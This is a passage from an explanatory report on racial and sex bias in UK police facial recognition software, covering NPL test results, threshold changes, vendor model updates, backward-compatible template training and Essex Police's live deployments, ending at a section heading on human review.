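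The ethnic makeup of the watchlist has a similar effect. Suppose the software confuses people only within each group, at equal rates. If the passers-by and the watchlist were both 30% Black, 50% white and 20% Asian, about 24% of false alerts would involve Black people, and the chance of at least eight out of ten doing so would be less than 1 in 3,000. If both were 50% Black, 35% white and 15% Asian, about 63% of false alerts would involve Black people, and that chance would be more than 1 in 5.

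The force's statement that the imbalance is not significant could therefore be correct only if Black people make up a very large share of the crowds, the watchlists or both. An outsider would need to know the ethnic composition of each to check this.

Big Brother Watch is describing the relative gap between groups, while the force is describing the absolute gap. If a quarter of the three million faces belonged to Black people, about one in 94,000 Black faces set off a false alert, compared with about one in 1.1 million other faces. A false alert was then about 12 times as likely for a Black passer-by. It was still very unlikely on any one walk past the cameras, but someone who lives near a regular deployment site may pass them hundreds of times.

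False alerts account for only some of the stops that end without further action. Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped after an alert without taking further action. The Metropolitan Police counted only 12 false alerts that year, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, so by the force's account the system had correctly identified nearly all of the 925. The watchlist can include people such as registered sex offenders whom officers stop to check that they are obeying court orders. Figures for stops without further action therefore can't measure errors by the software, although an unnecessary stop affects the person in much the same way whether or not the software was wrong.

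The force also relies on NPL's 2023 test of its live software, NEC's NeoFace. The test found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but significantly more false positives for Black participants at lower thresholds. The OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an expert rejected the force's claim that the study showed its live system to be free of bias.

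A strict threshold protects people by reducing false matches, but it leaves too few of them to compare the groups, as in NPL's test of Corsight's software. With Cognitec's software, the differences between groups were significant at 0.80 but not at 0.85. A difference in scores doesn't disappear at 0.6 just because false matches have become too rare to measure it, and even rare errors will happen occasionally across three million faces.

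Waiting for more false alerts would take a long time. If Black people would account for 25% of false alerts when the software treated everyone alike, a false match rate twice as high for them would raise their share to 40%. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 50 false alerts, or over four years at the 2025 rate. The force would also have to keep the same software, threshold and mix of locations throughout, or the alerts would no longer be comparable.

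## Why error rates differ between groups, and attempts to reduce the gap

Most of the gap in false matches that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured in Cognitec's product comes from the software. The gap was much smaller when NPL ran the same photographs and filler images through the Idemia algorithm that is due to replace it. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at a threshold where 2% of all searches for people not in the database returned a false match, the rate was 2.4% for Black participants and 1.5% for white ones. At a similar overall rate, Cognitec's software returned false matches about 140 times as often for Black participants as for white ones.

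### Training data

Unbalanced training data is the most common explanation. During training, a network learns to move each photograph's template away from the centres that represent other people, and the nearest centres matter most. If the training set contains few Black women, each has few close neighbours. The network can distinguish her from almost everyone else by features that many other Black women share, so it learns little about the finer differences between Black women. When police later search a gallery containing thousands of Black women, their templates may lie close together.

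Developers often don't know who is in their training sets. One popular academic set, MS-Celeb-1M, has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Companies generally don't publish details of their training sets.

NIST's 2019 study indirectly supports this explanation. Most of the algorithms falsely matched East Asian faces much more often than white ones in one-to-one comparisons, but some algorithms from Asian developers did not. Those developers probably trained on more Asian faces, although NIST did not investigate the cause.

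A shortage of training images doesn't easily explain every result. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software returned strangers about 25 times as often for Black women as for Black men. If a shortage were the whole cause, the company's training set would have to include many images of Black men and very few of Black women, which is possible but can't be checked by outsiders.

### Cameras and darker skin

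A camera usually sets its exposure for the whole scene. Against a bright background, this can leave dark skin underexposed and remove the shading that shows the shape of a face. In an experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, Black men had relatively high miss rates in dark images, which supports this explanation for missed matches.

The evidence that exposure causes false matches is weaker. NPL photographed Black men and Black women with the same cameras, yet Cognitec's software falsely matched the women far more often. Poor exposure would also have affected the Idemia test, where the gap was small. Poor exposure could still contribute if the software handles dark images badly, especially when both the probe and the gallery photograph are underexposed. NPL could not control the lighting in its gallery photographs, most of which were real custody photographs.

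Skin tone may not explain the gaps in error rates. The Federation of American Scientists notes that faces also differ in structure and that researchers don't yet know which aspects of appearance account for the gaps.

### Templates that lie close together

A model can place the templates of different people from one group too close together, which gives strangers in that group high similarity scores. NPL's results suggest that Cognitec's software does this with the templates of Black women. At the strict threshold of 0.90, the software correctly identified 90.1% of Black women and 90.5% of white men, so both groups matched their own photographs about equally well. But at 0.80, strangers passed the threshold far more often in searches for Black women than for white men.

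Unlike Black women, Black men were rarely mistaken for strangers, but they scored lower when the software compared them with their own photographs. A single cause, such as too few Black faces in the training data, would have to produce opposite errors in men and women.

False matches are more common in some groups because the network places the templates of different people in those groups closer together. The training data may be responsible, or the network may rely on features that vary less within those groups.

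### Whom the police search for

Even software with equal error rates would return more wrong candidates from some groups, because strangers usually resemble the person in the probe. NPL calculated who would rank first in non-mated searches without a threshold, using different assumptions about whom police search for:

| People searched for | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
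|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each group | 17% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Same mix as the population | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| Same mix as arrests | 4% | 19% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 47% |

If the software had no bias and police searched equally for each group, each group would make up about 17% of the people it wrongly returned. The software's bias reduced white men's share from 17% to 13%. Changing the mix of people searched for to match arrests then raised their share to 47%. NPL therefore concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

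The conclusion is less clear when police use a threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the software's bias more than doubled Black women's share of the wrong candidates, and switching to the arrest mix cut that share by about three quarters. The two effects were similar in size.

If false matches occur only within groups, the risk that a photograph in the gallery is wrongly matched depends on how often police search for people in that person's group, multiplied by how often the software confuses them. With the arrest mix and a threshold of 0.80, an Asian man's photograph would be wrongly matched nearly four times as often as a Black woman's, because police search for Asian men about seven times as often, which outweighs the software's higher rate of confusing Black women.

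Black people made up 4% of the population in NPL's census figures and almost 10% of arrests. Better facial recognition software would not change the racial mix of arrests, which depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop.

### Retraining or separate thresholds

Developers can add photographs of groups that are scarce in their training data. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to reduce the gaps but not remove them in the near term. Training sets are too large to check by hand, and developers first have to decide what counts as a group. A set with equal numbers of Black, white and East Asian faces could still contain few East Africans or few Koreans. Police can't retrain a commercial product, but they can refuse to buy one that performs badly. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, says in a series of written answers, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that algorithms bought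 with Home Office funding must undergo independent testing for bias.

Police could instead set a different threshold for each group. On NPL's photographs, thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and Asian men, 0.80 for Black men and Asian women, and 0.75 for white people would have kept the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of Cognitec's software to at most 3.2% in every group. The software would still have found at least 98% of the people in each group who were in the gallery. With a single threshold of 0.80, the FPIR ranged from zero to 9.9% across the groups.

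Using separate thresholds by race and sex would require someone to decide the race and sex of an unknown person in a CCTV still before running the search. A mistake would apply the wrong threshold, and people of mixed ancestry may not fit any of the categories. Police would also have to justify treating people differently by race under the Equality Act. Score adjustment of the kind Geradts tested might achieve some of the same effect without assigning people to groups, because it lowers the scores of faces that resemble many strangers.

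### The threshold British police raised and then lowered

A higher threshold for everyone needs no new software and no judgement about race. British police tried it for about a month.

The Home Office ran its own tests in 2022, after an upgrade, and found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than men and results that varied between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Jones told Parliament that the department commissioned NPL's test in winter 2023 and received initial findings in March 2024.

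Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered a higher match threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the decision in October. Ministers first heard of the bias that month.

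Council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey state that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. They also state that it had significantly harmed operational effectiveness, and record the complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Police had reason to be concerned, because a search that misses the right person can leave a victim's attacker unidentified.

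Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches also waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle this argument, because those figures include every search that returned anybody, right or wrong. At about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed results from roughly 10,500. Police would have lost about 500 good leads a month if one in twenty of those results contained the right person, and more than 5,000 if half did. They could have estimated the number by checking a sample of the lost results against cases they had since solved.

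The fall was also much larger than expected from NPL's photographs. With those, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would have reduced a 56% return rate only to about 32%. Police probes are often poorer than NPL's, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches. But the national gallery is about 100 times larger than NPL's and contains many more lookalikes, so the threshold may instead have removed mainly strangers. The reversal is easier to justify if many of the lost matches were correct.

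The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The inspectorate's return rate for the year to March 2026 was 74%, compared with 56% before the change, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published NPL's report. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had found out only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

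The Home Office responded that trained staff visually check every possible match, and its *Summary* says that police reissued their guidance to remind staff to do so. This safeguard relies on people rejecting lookalikes that the software ranked highly, and it leaves the software producing more of them for some groups. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's November 2026 report confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

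### A newer model

The police were using an old version of Cognitec's software. NPL tested version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias, but NPL's test can't confirm this because it covered only 5.5.

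The Home Office chose to replace the product instead. NPL tested Idemia's algorithm with the same searches it had used for Cognitec's. The right person always scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave perfect results in this test. NPL excluded comparisons between two participants who were identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those normally seen for one person.

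| Threshold | Measure | Everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | FPIR | 10.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| 2010 | FPIR | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| 2343 | FPIR | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 3052 to 3981 | FPIR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3052 to 3981 | TPIR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
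| 7727 | TPIR | 95.0% | 97.4% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| 8640 | TPIR | 90.0% | 95.2% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 82.0% | 88.8% |

This is a large improvement on Cognitec's software, which missed about 8% of people at the threshold needed to avoid all false matches. Black women still had the highest FPIR at low thresholds and the lowest true positive identification rate (TPIR) at high ones. Idemia's software separates matching from non-matching faces less clearly for Black women than for other groups, but on these photographs the separation was wide enough to avoid false matches while missing few people.

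Police are not yet using the new algorithm for national searches. In March 2026 Jones said that police would test it in the coming months as part of a £26 million investment. The Home Office now plans to make it available to forces from 2027.

### "No statistically significant bias"

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had no statistically significant bias. By March 2026 Jones was saying, more accurately, that police could use it at settings with no such bias. NPL found statistically significant differences outside the range of thresholds that gave perfect scores. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the software found Asian participants significantly more often than other participants.

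A small test can miss a serious gap because statistical significance depends partly on how many people are tested. At a threshold of 2010, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. NPL compared all six groups together and found that chance would produce differences this large about 7% of the time, just above the 5% limit for significance. The rates for the two groups of women differed by about 2.3 standard errors, which would have been significant if NPL had chosen that comparison in advance.

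The test included 60 Black women and 82 white women. With those numbers, even a direct comparison at that threshold would reliably detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more, and would miss a true gap of five points about half the time. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many participants, about 1,600.

Within the perfect range, there were no errors to compare. By the rule of three, zero false matches among 60 Black women is compatible with a true FPIR of up to 5% if each woman counts as one trial, or up to about 0.5% if each photograph counts as an independent trial. Even so, the test easily detected the gap in Cognitec's software, so it would also have detected a gap that large in Idemia's at the same overall error rate.

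Statistical significance is a weak test of fairness because a vendor or police force can pass it more easily by testing fewer people. A very large test, on the other hand, can find a significant difference that is too small to affect anyone. A better method is to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, then test enough people to show that the true gap is smaller. NPL's criteria don't require this, so a system can pass just by showing no significant difference.

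### Beyond the test photographs

The perfect range may disappear with a larger gallery. In NPL's results, the FPIR roughly halved each time the threshold rose by 140 points. If that pattern continued, expanding the gallery from 180,000 photographs to 19 million would raise the highest score for a stranger from about 3,050 to nearly 4,000, where the lowest scores for the right person begin. At a threshold of 3,052, the bottom of the perfect range, about 3% of non-mated searches would then return a stranger, and error rates would probably differ between groups again.

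Police could avoid this by setting the threshold somewhat higher. This would miss few people in clear photographs, where Idemia's software still found 99% of people at a threshold of 6040. But the same threshold could miss many people in poor probe images, such as CCTV stills. NPL's results at high thresholds suggest that Black women might be missed most often, though its photographs were too clear to test this.

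If that happens, forces may again ask for a lower threshold. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology*, whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias. Six days later, Jones told an MP that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that a chief constable sets one for all forces on the NPCC's behalf. The Home Office's *Summary* of the Idemia test says the recommended settings will draw on NPL's evidence, but police can consider changing them later as a matter of operational policy.

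## How updates and settings change results

When British police move from Cognitec's software to Idemia's, they will have to discard every template in the national search system, and a search with the same photo may then return a different candidate list. Something similar happens each time a vendor updates its model. An agency can also change its results without changing the model, for example by adjusting the minimum face size the software accepts, and people outside the agency rarely hear about such changes.

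### Why old and new templates don't mix

A template represents a face as a direction in space, but the space has no fixed orientation. During training, the loss depends only on the angles between templates and centres. Rotating all of them together, like turning a globe, would leave every angle unchanged, so training doesn't push two networks towards the same orientation. Networks trained on different photographs also produce different angles between the same faces. Their templates may contain different numbers of values, in which case software can't calculate an angle between them.

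If police searched an old gallery with a probe template from a new model, the probe would score close to zero even against a template of the same photograph, because the cosine between two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions is usually within 0.09 of zero. The best score in a gallery of 19 million would be about 0.23 and would belong to a random person. A search with an ordinary threshold would return nobody, and one that always returns 20 faces would return 20 random ones.

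Agencies therefore have to re-enrol the gallery from the original images, according to Essex Police's live search policy. At an assumed speed of 100 photographs a second, this would take 20 seconds for a watchlist of 2,000 faces, a little over two days for the 19 million images in the Police National Database, and 22 years for Clearview's 70 billion. More computers would shorten these times, but an agency that has deleted the original photographs and kept only the templates can't re-enrol its gallery.

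Re-enrolment can also change who can be found. When the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Cognitec's software, the gallery had slightly fewer than 180,000 filler images because the software could not extract a usable face from some photographs. When this happens, the software may store an empty template, so the photograph appears to be in the gallery but can never match anybody. A new version will fail on different photographs. If the old software could not process a man's only custody picture, he could appear on candidate lists for the first time after an update, without any new arrest.

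### An old threshold on a new scale

Police can't carry a threshold over from one version of a product to the next, or from one vendor's product to another's. The mistake is easier to make between versions because the scale still runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an update to Cognitec's software raised every score between two different people by 0.05, and police left the threshold at 0.80. Pairs that used to score 0.75 would now pass, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.80 would equal the old rate at 0.75. In NPL's test, that would be a rise from 2.7% to 13.1%, and from 9.9% to 38.5% for Black women. If the update raised the right person's scores by the same amount, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) would rise only from 99.0% to 99.5%. Operators would notice more searches returning a candidate and might think the update had improved the software.

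If all scores fell by 0.05 instead, the FPIR would drop to 0.2%, but the software would miss 26 people in every 1,000 mated searches, up from 10. Operators would probably not notice, because a miss looks the same as a search for someone who isn't in the gallery.

Live search is also sensitive to small shifts in scores or thresholds. NPL found that raising the threshold for Corsight's software by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts, so an update that added 3.5 points to strangers' scores would roughly double them. If an update added 5 points, a threshold of 55 would work as 50 did before, though the screen in the van would still show 55. At 50, the software failed NPL's equitability test with a watchlist of 18,000.

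Updates change how widely scores spread as well as their overall level, and they may move the scores of clear and blurred images differently, so moving the threshold may not restore the old results. A better model usually raises the right person's scores relative to strangers' scores. Police can then set the threshold to keep the old FPIR and find more people, or to keep the old TPIR and return fewer strangers. If nobody resets the threshold, the balance between finding more people and returning fewer strangers changes without anyone choosing it.

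### Fewer errors, but different ones

Suppose an old version misses the right person in 10 of 1,000 searches where that person is in the database. A new version finds 7 of those 10 people but misses 5 whom the old one found. It misses 8 in total, so the miss rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, and the vendor can fairly announce an improvement. But the outcome changed in 12 searches, and in 5 of them it got worse.

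The two miss rates are not enough to work out how many outcomes changed. If misses fall from 10 to 8, the new version may have fixed 2 cases and broken none, which changes 2 outcomes. It may also have fixed all 10 and broken 8 others, which changes 18.

Non-mated searches can change in the same way, which can affect people who have done nothing wrong. If the old version returned a stranger in 27 of 1,000 such searches and the new one does so in 20, the two sets of searches may not overlap. The new version would then return strangers in 20 searches where the old one returned no one.

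Retraining the same network design on the same photographs can change results when images are poor. Pangelinan and colleagues trained ten models this way, and on tiny faces all ten agreed on the top match in only a third of searches where the person was in the database. A vendor's update that also changes the training data and the network's design should produce at least as much disagreement on such images.

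Machine-learning researchers call the newly broken cases "negative flips". In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce them in image classification. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to the examples the old one had got right, so that the new model would be less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. A similar method might reduce the 5 broken face searches in the example, but a vendor would need to measure negative flips as well as average accuracy.

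### Keeping old templates through an update

Researchers have also looked for ways to update a model without re-enrolling the gallery. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), Shen, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon's cloud company aimed to train a new model whose templates could be compared directly with old ones. Much later work builds on their method.

Their first idea was to penalise the new model whenever its template of a photograph lay far from the old model's template of the same photograph. This failed: searching an old gallery with the new templates was no better than carrying on with the old model. They then used the old model's centres, the directions that represent each person in the training set. The new network has to place each photograph near the right centre in its own arrangement and also near the right centre in the old one:

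$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new centres}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{old centres}}$$

The number λ sets how much the old arrangement counts. The old centres stay fixed throughout, so they anchor the new templates in the old space.

Shen and colleagues trained their face models on about 1.7 million pictures of 59,000 celebrities and tested them on a separate set of 3,531 people. They counted a new model as compatible with an old one if its probe templates, searched against the old model's gallery templates, scored higher on the chosen accuracy measure, such as TPIR, than the old model's probe templates did. Their models met this test, and they reported no loss of accuracy.

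Later researchers found that compatibility reduces accuracy. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) reports that when both probe and gallery use the new model, a compatible version is significantly less accurate than one trained without the compatibility requirement. The old model's arrangement of images constrains the new model, even where that arrangement was bad. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) identifies groups that the old model could not tell apart as one cause, and shifts the old model's group centres slightly during training so that the new model doesn't have to copy the confusion.

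If an old model placed the templates of many Black women too close together, a new model trained to fit that arrangement could reproduce some of the problem. The rest would remain in the old templates, because a new probe cannot restore detail that the old model left out of the gallery. A police force that wants an update to reduce bias therefore has a strong reason to re-enrol every image in its gallery.

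Other methods replace the gallery's templates gradually or convert them. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) describes a method that keeps the search running while the system re-enrols the gallery. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) measures performance when only a chosen share of the gallery has new templates. With either approach, the same search could return different candidate lists on Monday and Friday, although the agency would describe its software the same way on both days.

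Converting templates suits agencies that can't reprocess the original photographs. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) updates the stored templates without using the original images. *Bi-C2R* (2025) addresses the same restriction in person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person across different cameras. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) instead translates each new query into the feature space of the old gallery.

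Each of these methods adds something a person would need to repeat a search, such as the conversion formula or a list of which photographs had new templates that day. Results can also change even when templates remain comparable. The compatibility test of Shen and colleagues compares average accuracy, so a model can pass it even if some searches that used to succeed now fail.

### Changes that leave the model alone

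A new face detector could change results even if the matching model stayed the same. During its Cognitec test, NPL re-ran 28 probes after marking the eyes by hand, because the first results looked wrong. In some, the software could not find the eyes, and in others a small face in the background had caused a false recognition. A better detector could change all of these results. A new method of resizing images could also change results, because the model would receive slightly different pixels.

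Settings have similar effects. After three false alerts in August 2025, Essex Police and their supplier raised the minimum face width for a live search from 50 pixels to 60, Jennings reports. The width of a face in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a passer-by now has to come about 17% closer before the system searches for them. The clearer picture should reduce errors, but the software has less time to capture it. The system never searches for people whose faces don't reach 60 pixels, such as those who turn off early. The force also set a minimum face width of 100 pixels for watchlist pictures, so the system can no longer look for someone whose only photograph shows a smaller face.

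A setting can also fail. The force traced its first false alert, in October 2024, to a thumbnail on the watchlist. Corsight helped to reconfigure the software to reject such images, and the force expected this to prevent a repeat. But on 18 August 2025 the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte picture that, according to Jennings, it should have rejected, and this produced another false alert.

The force's live search procedure attributes the three August alerts to the quality of the uploaded images rather than an error in the algorithm. That explanation fits the tiny picture best. Jennings describes the quality of the second image as reasonable. The third was a side view in a 216-kilobyte file, well above the recommended size, and a rule about face width would not exclude it if the face was large enough. A model that gives a stranger a score of 75 because the watchlist image is a side view has still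 made an error, even if a better photograph would have prevented it.

Essex Police's procedure lets the authorising officer lower the threshold for a single operation if the intelligence justifies it and the officer records the reasons. It also allows the threshold to be adjusted for a particular watchlist image. The force used a threshold of 55 in every deployment up to February 2026, but knowing the standard setting is not enough to know which threshold applied on a given day. The brief threshold increase of 2024 had a large effect on national searches, although the model did not change.

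The gallery changes daily as police add and delete photographs. Suppose the right person ranks 18th in a list of 20, behind 17 strangers. If the gallery grows by a quarter, about 21 strangers will probably outscore him and he will drop off the list, although his score hasn't changed. Deletions can bring a person back onto the list, but can also remove someone whom an earlier search returned.

Computer hardware makes smaller differences. Computers round numbers, and a graphics chip may add them in a different order from an ordinary processor, which changes the last digits. A score of 0.80003 on one machine could be 0.79998 on another. In NPL's Cognitec results, at a threshold of 0.80, a difference of 0.0001 would change whether the system returned somebody in about one in 10,000 non-mated searches. That is too rare to affect an error rate, but it could matter in a particular case. A vendor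 that stores templates with fewer digits to save memory can cause larger differences.

A vendor that runs its software on its own servers can change the model without the customer installing anything. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.7 million predictions made between 2020 and 2022 by commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. Some services became less accurate on particular test sets, while others kept about the same overall accuracy but began to make errors on different kinds of data. The study covered tasks such as image tagging and speech recognition, not face search, so it can't show how fast face-matching services change, but it does show that a service can change from one year to the next under the same name.

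More than one company may be able to make such changes. In Essex, Corsight supplies the recognition algorithm and Digital Barriers supplies the software and cloud systems it runs on, according to Biometric Update.

Agencies can run their own checks. Essex Police put volunteers on a special watchlist and have them walk past the cameras at the start of deployments. This would reveal a system that had stopped working, but not a modest decline. If the TPIR fell from 89% to 80%, the cameras would recognise about eight of ten volunteers instead of nine, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The check is even less useful for detecting a rise in false alerts. If the rate doubled from 1 in 50,000 faces to 1 in 25,000, the force would see only one extra false alert for every 50,000 people passing the cameras.

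### Which version did the test cover?

It can be hard to connect a test to a product, as with the search software in the Police National Database. In November 2021, police installed version 5.5.0 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which was already a year old, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2*.

Wilding and Boffey reported that correct matches rose sevenfold after that upgrade. If both versions searched for the same people, the old one missed at least six of every seven that the new one found. A search before November 2021 that returned nobody was therefore weak evidence that the person wasn't in the database. Repeating those searches could have given police new leads in unsolved cases, but also new false matches.

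Cognitec has kept changing the product since. Version 5.5 uses a matching algorithm called B12 and version 5.9 uses B16. In between, the company replaced the face detector in B14. Cognitec (2025) announced that its latest release handled faces turned as far as profile much better, and that it had extended its training data to reduce demographic differences. A police force that moved from 5.5 to 5.9 would change the detector, the model and the training data together. It could measure the combined effect, but could not easily tell which change caused it.

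NIST's results don't give the error rate of either B12 or B16. The algorithm that Cognitec most recently sent to NIST, cognitec_007, belongs to a separate series with a different template size, speed and memory use. The company told Biometric Update that the algorithm's accuracy and bias lay somewhere between those of B12 and B16. In NIST's tests, the company's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for cognitec_007 in 2024. This is good evidence that the company has improved its technology, but some of the improvement may have come before B12.

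Vendors often answer a critical test by pointing to a newer version. Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. An earlier audit had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated that audit in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

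Amazon replied that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two faces. The tasks are different, so the audit is limited as evidence about police searches. The version may have been outdated, but the criticism still applies to the one customers were using in August. Outsiders can't easily check Amazon's claim, because they can't run an old model once a company has replaced it on its own servers. Cognitec's reply to NPL's findings also fails to address the version in use, since British police were not searching with the newer one.

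For Essex's live system, the published evidence covers at least two named versions and several unnamed ones:

| Date | Evidence | Software named |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | NIST comparisons, supplied by Corsight during procurement | Corsight_003 |
| July 2024 | The force's acceptance test with police officers | none |
| February 2025 | Cambridge street test with actors | none |
| May 2025 | Laboratory test on street video from 2022 | Apollo 4 |
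| April 2026 onwards | Police deployments | none |

The acceptance test produced no false positives at a threshold of 45. Essex Police took this to mean that the setting was safe, but chose 55 for deployments. After the Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised Black people more often than white people, the force asked the supplier to improve the software. The supplier had made adjustments by November 2025, according to ecda, and Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the force believes the update corrected the problem.

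The update probably came after NPL's test, so the two main accuracy figures, 89% and 50.7%, may not apply to the software now in use. The force has not published a test showing that the gap has closed. Its April 2026 policy still cites the Cambridge and NPL tests to justify the threshold of 55, and doesn't identify the current software version. The policy says that the force uses academic tests "where necessary" and lists upgraded software as one reason for a new test.

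NPL's results suggest that closing the gap might take a large adjustment. White men had the same TPIR at a threshold of 40 as Black men had at 55, so matching them would mean raising white men's scores by about 15 points. If strangers' scores for white men rose just as much, their FPIR with NPL's full watchlist would go from zero to about 0.35%. With a watchlist of 2,000, the same change would produce only one false alert in about 26,000 passes. Corsight may have found a better way, such as retraining that raises scores only for correct matches, or it may have lowered the scores of Black men, which would mean finding fewer wanted people. Only a new test could show which of these happened.

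The results since April 2026 also cannot show what the update did, because Essex Police changed the algorithm, the camera settings and the minimum face sizes in the same period. Even at the old rate of false alerts, the force would have had roughly a 58% chance of recording none across 353,000 faces.

The system raised about one correct alert for every 7,400 faces before the pause and one for every 2,000 afterwards. Updated software that recognises more wanted people could explain part of this increase, as could larger watchlists, better locations or a rule change that added missing people whom police consider at medium risk. The force could isolate the software's effect by running both versions on the same video with the same watchlist, as NPL does.

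Essex Police's own documents differ on why the force paused. Jennings dates the pause to 26 August 2025, after the three false alerts, while another document says the force paused after receiving the Cambridge study. Both may have contributed. The reason matters because false alerts caused by bad watchlist pictures call for new settings, while a gap in recognition between Black and white people calls for a new model or threshold.

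### Software that police never updated

Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it, according to Biometric Update. They stopped using it in 2025 without giving an official reason. The algorithm predated the large neural networks that greatly improved face recognition, so the force missed nearly all of those gains.

Keeping old software makes it easier to explain why a repeated search gives a different result. Someone who repeated a 2013 search in 2023 would have used the same software, so any difference would have come from the gallery, the settings or the way the operator prepared the probe. But if the software wrongly matched a stranger to a suspect in 2013, it would probably do so again ten years later, and a detective might take the second result as confirmation of the first.

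Facial recognition software that is not updated falls further behind as other software improves. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations with cooperative subjects. At that pace, an algorithm not updated for 14 years would make over 100 times as many errors as a current one. This is only an illustration, since the pace varies and police images are harder to match. Cognitec's false match rate for older West African women fell more slowly, halving about every three years.

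Britain's delay is shorter, but it has continued even though police chiefs learned of the bias in 2024. If the Home Office introduces Idemia's algorithm in 2027 as planned, police will have searched with version 5.5 for at least five years. Replacing a system of this size takes time, and a rushed change could introduce new errors. But Cognitec was selling newer versions for much of that period, and the Home Office could have tested one on the photographs NPL already had to find out whether an upgrade was a useful stopgap.

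New South Wales Police replaced their old product with an open-source model that they adapted themselves. This could make searches easier to check, because the force controls when the model changes and can keep an exact copy of each version. An outside expert could also download the original model, but would need the force to share its adaptations. The force also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do, including testing each change for accuracy and bias.

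Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators could insist on contracts that limit how long an agency may use a version. A five-year limit would have ended use of the 2011 algorithm in 2016. Because each required update would change search results, agencies would have to test the new version on their own kind of images and reset the threshold before switching. They would also need to keep the old version working, because the new one can't show what a past search returned.

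## What human review catches, and how wrong matches lead to arrests

Whichever version of the software runs a search, a person is supposed to look at the result before police act on it. The Home Office relies heavily on this step. When it published the National Physical Laboratory's findings of bias in the national search software, it wrote in its *Summary* that police were confident their training and procedures "protect the public from the identified bias". It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Psychologists have been testing how well people compare photographs of strangers, the skill this step depends on, for much longer.

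### Why the comparison is hard

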